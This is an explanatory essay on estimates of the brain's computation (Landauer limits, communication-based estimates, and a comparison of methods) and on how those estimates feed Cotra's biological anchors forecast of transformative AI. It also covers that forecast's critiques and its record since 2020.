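The limit method looks for a ceiling in physics. Erasing a bit means putting a memory into one definite state whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, and because total entropy cannot fall, the lost disorder has to go somewhere else, usually into the surroundings as heat. By Landauer's principle, the minimum energy for this is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At the brain's temperature of 310 kelvin, that is about 3×10^-21 joules per bit. The brain runs on at most about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second:

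20 joules per second ÷ 3×10^-21 joules per bit ≈ 7×10^21 bits erased per second

Sandberg's *Energetics of the Brain and AI* (2016) gives 1.6×10^22 because it uses 1.3×10^-21 joules per bit, less than half the formula's value at this temperature. Both figures are on the high side, since perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes to upkeep rather than signalling.

If the brain worked like a digital computer, it could perform at most about 10^21 FLOP/s, because an ordinary 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one and so erases at least 8 bits. Existing designs for digital multipliers erase about 500 bits per 8-bit multiplication, which would lower the cap to 10^19 FLOP/s. But the brain may not compute this way, and the number of bits a computation must erase doesn't determine how many FLOP it takes. For example, finding the two prime factors of a large number can take an enormous number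 of FLOP, but it need not erase any bits, because the original number can be recovered from the factors.

The ceiling of 7×10^21 therefore also depends on assuming that the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce such an operation. The physicists Jess Riedel and Jared Kaplan expected something like this to be true. Riedel pointed out that perception consists largely of throwing information away. Trillions of photons reach the eye, but the brain may only need to decide whether to dodge a rock to the left or the right. Kaplan thought that a system can rarely do much with a bit before erasing it.

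Reversible computing is the main difficulty for this argument. In principle, a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, erasing almost nothing, and the extra time and memory are manageable. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Christiano says that for this reason Landauer's principle alone cannot provide an upper bound. He imagines proteins that multiply large matrices directly. Under the principle, those multiplications would have to be reversible, but reversible ones are just as useful for deep learning. If the brain had access to such proteins, it might have relied on them from the start, so there is no reason to treat erasing bits as the default.

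Christiano nevertheless thinks the brain doesn't compute reversibly, because reversible hardware is extraordinarily hard to build. A reversible machine cannot use energy to force its parts into a known state, so it has to work with whatever state they are in. The brain's parts are warm, noisy and large compared with molecules, and they depend on chemicals drifting across gaps, which wastes energy. A single cortical spike uses more than 10 billion times the Landauer minimum for one bit, and the V100 uses about a billion times the minimum on each FLOP.

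The brain's use of ATP, the molecule that supplies most of its energy, gives a stricter upper limit. Carlsmith estimates that the brain can use about 10^20 ATP molecules per second. Christiano was willing to bet that the brain needs at least ten of them to do as much useful computation as one FLOP. If he is right, matching the brain would take no more than about 10^19 FLOP/s.

Sandberg gives another reason to think the brain is far from the limit. In one simple model of a neural network, each spike loses about one bit of information. With 10^11 neurons firing once a second, the brain would lose only 10^11 bits per second, and its energy use would be about 100 billion times the theoretical minimum. The model is too simple to settle how many bits the brain erases, but it shows how loose the upper bound could be.

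Carlsmith concludes that matching the brain is very unlikely to require more than 7×10^21 FLOP/s, and he expects that 10^20 or 10^21 is also more than enough. He doesn't call 7×10^21 a hard physical limit. The arguments he finds most convincing are about how wasteful the brain's parts are, and they hardly use Landauer's principle. He also relies on the confidence of experts, who were not unanimous. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought some nearly reversible processes might contribute to the brain's computation.

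### Communication

A computer with fast arithmetic and slow connections spends much of its time waiting for data. If engineers and evolution both balance computation and communication, the amount of information moving around the brain may indicate how much computing it does. Communication is also easier to estimate than computation, because spikes carry most long-distance messages.

*Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), by AI Impacts, applies a supercomputer benchmark to the brain. TEPS, or traversed edges per second, measures how fast a machine can follow the links of a large random network. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, treated neurons as the points of such a network, synapses as its links, and each spike through a synapse as one traversal. Multiplying the number of synapses by the average firing rate gives 0.18×10^14 to 6.4×10^14 TEPS. The fastest machine on the benchmark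 at the time reached 0.23×10^14.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* converts this into FLOP/s using the ratio in eight supercomputers, which typically performed about 530 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the ratio holds for the brain, the result is about 10^16 to 3×10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts did not investigate whether it does, and there is reason to doubt it. Engineers created the TEPS benchmark partly because they thought supercomputer makers had favoured arithmetic over moving data, and a better balanced machine would perform fewer FLOP/s for each TEPS.

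This estimate is also not fully independent of the mechanistic method, because a traversal is a spike through a synapse and both methods start by counting those spikes. AI Impacts then assigns about 530 FLOP to each spike, while Carlsmith assigns 1 to 100 at the synapse.

Christiano compared communication in the brain with communication in a single V100 GPU. If a neuron fires about once a second and the timing of a spike matters to the millisecond, a spike has about 1,000 possible times and so carries about 10 bits. Timing it to the microsecond would only double that. From the number and length of the brain's fibres, he estimated that up to 10^9 bytes per second travel across the brain and up to 10^11 between nearby neurons. A V100 moves 3×10^11 bytes per second to and from other chips, 300 times the brain's long-distance figure, and 10^12 to and from its own memory, 10 times the figure for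 nearby neurons. Someone who knew nothing else about the two systems might guess that the brain also computes no more than a V100, which performs 10^14 FLOP/s.

But Carlsmith shows that comparing memory supports the opposite conclusion. At one byte per synapse, storing the brain's synaptic weights would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together perform 3×10^17 to 3×10^18 FLOP/s. The ratio of communication to computation has also changed as hardware has developed. Christiano noted that older general-purpose processors did less computing per byte moved than the chips now used for AI, so applying the older processors' ratio would give a very low estimate for the brain.

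He hoped to replace the simple comparison with a formula for how much a system gains from more computation and how much from more communication. With such a formula, one could argue that a brain capable of 10^20 FLOP/s but with so little communication would be badly designed, since evolution could have improved it by moving resources from computation to communication. Nobody had worked this out by 2020. Carlsmith thought the approach promising but had not checked the figures and gives them little weight.

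### Comparing the four methods

| Method | FLOP/s | What it can show | Main weakness | Weight Carlsmith gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10^13 to 10^17 | An amount that is enough, if the simplified model keeps what matters | Nobody knows which details matter | Most |
| Functional, retina (Moravec) | 10^12 to 10^15 | The rough cost of the retina's central tasks, scaled up | Omits many functions; the scaling factor is disputed | Some, as a ballpark |
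| Functional, retina (networks) | 10^16 to 10^20 | What it might cost to predict neurons closely | The networks may be much too large | Weak evidence for more than 10^17 |
| Functional, visual cortex | 10^13 to 3×10^17 | Whether the mechanistic range is far too low | Both key numbers are largely guesses | Weak |
| Limit | Ceilings from 10^19 to 7×10^21 | An upper bound, if each FLOP replaces at least one bit erasure | Reversible computing breaks the link in principle | Fairly strong against more than 10^21 |
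| Communication | At most 10^14 (V100); 10^16 to 3×10^17 (TEPS) | What the brain would compute if it were balanced like a computer | The balance may differ in brains | Little |

Most of these ranges overlap between 10^13 and 10^17. The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the ranges cover three or four orders of magnitude and many share inputs. The brain's energy supply sets the upper bound in the limit method and is also a reason for the low firing rate in the mechanistic method. Counts of neurons or synapses appear in nearly every row. The same advisers also influenced several of the methods. Christiano contributed to the communication and limit arguments, and Amodei suggested the comparison with the visual cortex. Moravec's estimate and the visual cortex estimate are the most useful checks on the mechanistic method, because they start from programs that perform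 a task and don't depend on how much computation a spike requires.

Estimates based on the retina alone range from 10^12 to 10^20, depending on the model and the scaling factor, and the two communication estimates don't overlap. The high figures come mainly from networks that predict the behaviour of neurons in detail, as does the estimate of roughly 10^21 from the simulated pyramidal cell. Either neurons do something important that simple models miss, or these networks use more computation than necessary to reproduce what neurons do. Carlsmith leans towards the second explanation.

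His probabilities for a model of every neuron and synapse reflect this, and the appendix gives his reasons for each band:

- **Below 10^13 (about 15%).** Neurons would have to fire less than once every ten seconds on average, or one FLOP would have to cover several spikes. Learning and dendrites would also have to cost almost nothing.
- **10^13 to 10^15 (about 30%).** This is the usual approach of one FLOP per spike through a synapse, with simple neurons. Even basic neuron models use about 5×10^14 when updated every millisecond, which leaves little room for dendrites.
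- **10^15 to 10^17 (about 30%).** The extra factor of 100 makes room for learning and more complicated neurons. Carlsmith's best guess is that short-term changes in synaptic strength alone take a few FLOP per spike.
- **10^17 to 10^21 (about 20%).** He sees little positive evidence that the model needs this much. But the large neuron networks point here, as does updating every synapse at each time-step, and the band is wide enough to cover mistakes he has not thought of.
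- **Above 10^21 (about 5%).** The arguments about wasted energy would have to fail. He keeps some probability here because the experts could be wrong, and because chemical processes that are cheap for the brain might be extremely expensive to reproduce with arithmetic.

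## From brain computation to AI forecasts

Carlsmith's figure covers running a finished system, but a forecaster also needs to know how much computation it takes to train one and when somebody could afford to do so. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) set out a way to estimate both from a figure like Carlsmith's. TAI is transformative AI, which changes the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 algorithms, then estimates when cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms will make the training affordable.

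She bases the first estimate on six starting points from biology, which she calls anchors. Five of them depend on how fast the brain computes.

### From running a brain to training one

The lifetime anchor has the simplest arithmetic. It supposes that training a machine takes about as much computation as a child's brain performs while growing up. A billion seconds is about 32 years, Cotra's rough figure for how long people take to reach their most productive age:

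10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

That is only ten times what DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Cotra doubted that machines learn as efficiently as children. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, had processed about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes, and was still much less useful than a person in nearly every job that involves language. Babies may also start with knowledge that evolution built in, such as a sense of what faces look like. Paul Christiano had also found that artefacts tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. She therefore multiplied the estimate by about 1,000, a choice she calls somewhat arbitrary, and got 10^27. She then reduced the probability of amounts that companies could already afford, because if those were enough, a company would probably have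 built such a system by then. This moved the median to 10^28.

The three neural network anchors start from the brain's speed, and Cotra gives them most of the weight in her forecast. She takes 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain and raises it to 10^16 for the AI model, because she expects 2020 designs to be somewhat less efficient than the brain. The model performs 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person handles in one second. For a language model, that amount of data is three or four words.

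Next she estimates the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Existing networks typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she expects a model working at human speed to process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. She settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, which gives 3×10^14 parameters, similar to the number of synapses in the brain. She then calculates the number of training examples using a scaling rule for neural networks, which raises the number of parameters to the power 0.8 and multiplies the result by 1,700. This gives about 6.5×10^14 examples, or roughly two per parameter.

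The last input is the effective horizon length, which is how long the model has to run before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, it may be about a second. For running a company, it could be years. In the medium-horizon version, the middle value is 8.8 hours, or about 32,000 seconds:

10^16 FLOP per second × 3.2×10^4 seconds per example × 6.5×10^14 examples ≈ 2×10^35 FLOP

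Cotra's own median for this anchor is lower, about 3×10^34. She worked with a probability distribution for each input instead of multiplying single values.

She calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. A transformative system would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, and evolution selected for that ability over generations that lasted months or years. Training a system to have it might require equally long trials. But people can reward a promising step long before its results are known, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to longer ones.

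| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median training FLOP | Weight | If the brain figure is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation over 32 years | 10^28 | 5% | About 10 times more |
| Neural network, short horizon (about 32 seconds) | The brain's speed | 10^31 | 20% | 60 to 100 times more |
| Neural network, medium horizon (about 9 hours) | The brain's speed | 3×10^34 | 30% | 60 to 100 times more |
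| Neural network, long horizon (about a year) | The brain's speed | 10^38 | 15% | 60 to 100 times more |
| Genome | The brain's speed, and one parameter per byte of the human genome | 3×10^33 | 10% | About 10 times more |
| Evolution | Computation by all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% | No change |

The remaining 10% is for the possibility that training takes more computing power than any anchor predicts. Anchors that use the brain figure therefore have 80% of the weight.

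The evolution anchor doesn't depend on Carlsmith's or any other estimate for the human brain, because tiny animals account for most of the computation. Cotra assumes that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm, 10^4 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds of evolution, this comes to 10^41 FLOP. The worm's figure is close to its number of synapses, so the anchor, like Carlsmith's method, fits a rule of thumb that estimates computation from the number of synapses.

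### What a tenfold error does to the date

In the neural network anchors, a higher estimate of the brain's computation raises training computation in two ways. The model performs more FLOP per second, and it also has more parameters, so it needs more training examples. By the scaling rule, a tenfold increase in FLOP per second multiplies training computation by 10 × 10^0.8, or about 63. Cotra rounds this to a hundred.

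How far a hundredfold error moves the forecast dates depends on how fast affordable computation grows. According to a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Cotra assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years and that the price of computation halves every two and a half. She also assumed that, after 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest country's GDP. Together, these trends multiply what developers can afford by about 2.5 each year. A hundredfold error therefore moves the date for a neural network anchor by about five years, or about eight once spending has reached its cap. For the lifetime and genome anchors, the shift is half as large. The date for the whole forecast should move somewhat less than the neural network dates, because a fifth of the forecast's weight doesn't depend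 on the brain figure.

Horizon length matters more than this. Going from the short horizon to the long one multiplies training computation by ten million, an increase that takes about 18 years at the same rate.

Misreading Carlsmith can cause a larger error in the brain figure. Ted Sanders and Ari Allyn-Feuer, who argue that transformative AI by 2043 is very unlikely, read his four methods as giving a range of 10^15 to 10^21 FLOP/s. The report doesn't support this, since its main method gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17. Their range starts at his central estimate and ends near his ceiling, so its midpoint, 10^18, is a thousand times his central estimate. Using that midpoint in the neural network anchors would multiply the estimated training computation by about 250,000 and delay the forecast date by about 14 years.

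Using Carlsmith's figure, Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, according to Epoch AI. Its median forecast was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

### Whether the brain is a guide to AI at all

An estimate of the brain's computation could be correct and still not help predict when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky (2021) argues this in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* through invented conversations with Moravec and later forecasters. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. Machines and brains use energy too differently for the comparison to be useful, and he expects the same to be true of computation. In his view, the computing power needed to build AI falls as people learn more about how to build it, and forecasters can't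 work out how fast from biology.

Yudkowsky is confident that a program could match a person with fewer FLOP/s than the brain usefully performs, partly because neurons are slow. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, while a chip can perform billions of steps one after another in that time. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but a slow parallel machine can't always imitate a fast serial one. This argument is compatible with Carlsmith's claim that his figure is probably enough. It is more of a problem for Cotra, because her weights are meant to describe the minimum computation that training would require with 2020 algorithms.

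Cotra's neural network anchors take the size of the model from the brain and most of the rest from experience with artificial networks. The comparison with watts is therefore a fair warning, but it overstates how much she borrows from the brain. Her forecast will be wrong if artificial networks turn out to need a much smaller or larger model than the brain suggests, though not in the same way as a forecast based on the brain's 20 watts.

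Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, replied that most of the critique is aimed at assumptions Cotra doesn't make. He said she asks when it will become affordable to build AI by scaling up the networks of 2020, without assuming that it will be built that way. If somebody finds a cheaper way, AI will come sooner. He had already argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, that the method gives a rough latest date. This reading also fits Carlsmith's work better, because he estimates how much computation is enough, which is what an upper limit requires. However, Cotra preferred to treat her probabilities as a rough central estimate, because obstacles other than computation might cause delays.

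Yudkowsky had anticipated the idea of an upper limit, which holds only if the scaled-up system works. He suspected that a brain-sized version of GPT-3 would stop improving at about the level one might expect of a GPT-4. That prediction has held up badly, since developers have gone far beyond that level with descendants of the same design. But they also changed how they train and run these systems, so the exact system he described remains untested.

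Byrnes accepts the comparison with the brain but thinks Cotra chose the wrong part of it. He argues that if people learn by an algorithm quite unlike today's deep networks, and researchers will one day understand it, then what a brain does between birth and adulthood is the natural guide to training. The huge amounts of data that today's networks need would be irrelevant. The argument that some company would already have built such a system would also be irrelevant, because no company can use an undiscovered algorithm.

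He also objects to the factor of 1,000, because Carlsmith's figure already estimates the computing power needed to imitate the brain on a computer, and a further penalty for human engineering counts the same inefficiency twice. Byrnes expects the factor to be well below 1 after engineers have had a few years to improve the programs, because a program need not copy the brain's wiring. For example, one line of code for a sine wave could replace a circuit of 30 neurons that produces a steady rhythm. On his assumptions, he thought it plausible that a full training run would cost less than $10 million.

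The double-counting objection works against Christiano's comparison with natural products, but it doesn't rebut the point about GPT-3's hundred lifetimes of reading. That point is evidence about how existing networks learn, and Byrnes sets it aside by assuming a different algorithm. The two lifetime estimates are compatible because Cotra's 10^27 or 10^28 is for the networks of 2020, while an estimate below 10^24 could be right for an algorithm that nobody has yet.

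### The record since 2020

In 2022, Cotra brought her own median forward to 2040. The next year, Tom Davidson extended the model to let AI speed up AI research, which moved its median from 2053 to 2043. Both dates now look late to many forecasters. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander tries to identify which input was wrong, using John Crox's comparison of the model's assumptions with what happened up to 2025.

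The comparison uses effective computation, which is the physical computation available for training multiplied by gains in the efficiency of algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Their forecasts of spending and chip prices were close. They didn't allow for longer training runs, which helped physical computation alone grow by a factor of 3.6 a year. Their main error was on algorithms, which they expected to become 30% more efficient each year, but efficiency tripled each year. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, the forecast date moved to 2030.

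Astral Codex Ten traces the mistake to a single study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match an older program halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, and wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. Later work found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on easy ones like that image test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had also pointed out that the model was overconfident because it used single values for some growth rates instead of ranges. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the typical forecast in 2026.

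Faster algorithms also change how a training run compares with Cotra's medians, which assume 2020 algorithms. For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP is a hundredth of her median for the lifetime anchor, the lowest of the six. But if efficiency tripled every year for six years, 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would be equivalent to about 7×10^28 FLOP in 2020. This is somewhat above the lifetime median but more than 100 times below the short-horizon one. The conversion is rough because nobody has measured algorithmic progress on a transformative task.

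Cotra was wrong about how quickly developers would gain effective computation, but the failed growth rates are not evidence about the brain. They would have made the forecast wrong even if Carlsmith's number were exactly right. A real test would need a transformative system whose training computation is known. Even then, the result would depend on the brain figure, the horizon length and the scaling rule together. If training took less computation than expected, for example, the reason could be that brains compute less than Carlsmith thought or that short horizons were enough.

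Google's 2022 language model PaLM used 2.5×10^24 FLOP in training, according to Epoch AI. This is more than the unadjusted lifetime total of 10^24, but PaLM did not transform the world, so that total cannot simply be taken as enough to train transformative AI. Either the brain performs more than 10^15 FLOP/s, or networks of that period learned less efficiently than children. The networks needed much more data than children do, which suggests the second explanation.

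Evidence about horizons is harder to interpret, because the length of the tasks a model can complete can differ from the length of the trials it needed in training. Alexander treats the shortest horizon as ruled out, since models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and, by February 2026, were approaching tasks that take a day. But Cotra had listed the transfer of skills from short tasks to long ones as a reason short horizons might suffice, and success on day-long tasks could be a sign of such transfer.

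### Brain figures in later work

Current forecasts rely much less on the brain. The ones that Astral Codex Ten discusses are based on the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, and on estimates of how long those tasks must become before AI can seriously speed up its own development. They don't require an estimate of what a neuron computes. Growth in effective computation remains central to forecasting, but forecasters can now compare it with the performance of real systems.

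*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, draws on the work of Moravec and Cotra. It simulates how AI might change output, investment and work. The model links the computation available for training and running AI to the share of tasks that AI can do and the number of "digital workers" available to do them.

Estimating how many digital workers a set of chips could run requires a figure for the computation each worker uses, and Carlsmith's estimate for the brain is an obvious candidate. At 10^15 FLOP/s, one worker running all year would use about 3×10^22 FLOP. This treats an amount that Carlsmith thought was probably enough to match a person as the amount every worker needs. If a better program could do the same work with a tenth of the computation, the same chips could run ten times as many workers, and a count that still assumed 10^15 FLOP/s per worker would miss nine-tenths of them.

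People make the same substitution when they divide the world's computing power by 10^15 to estimate how many digital minds it could support. They also assume that a machine with a person's abilities has a mind, but Carlsmith's definition of matching the brain doesn't require the machine to be conscious.
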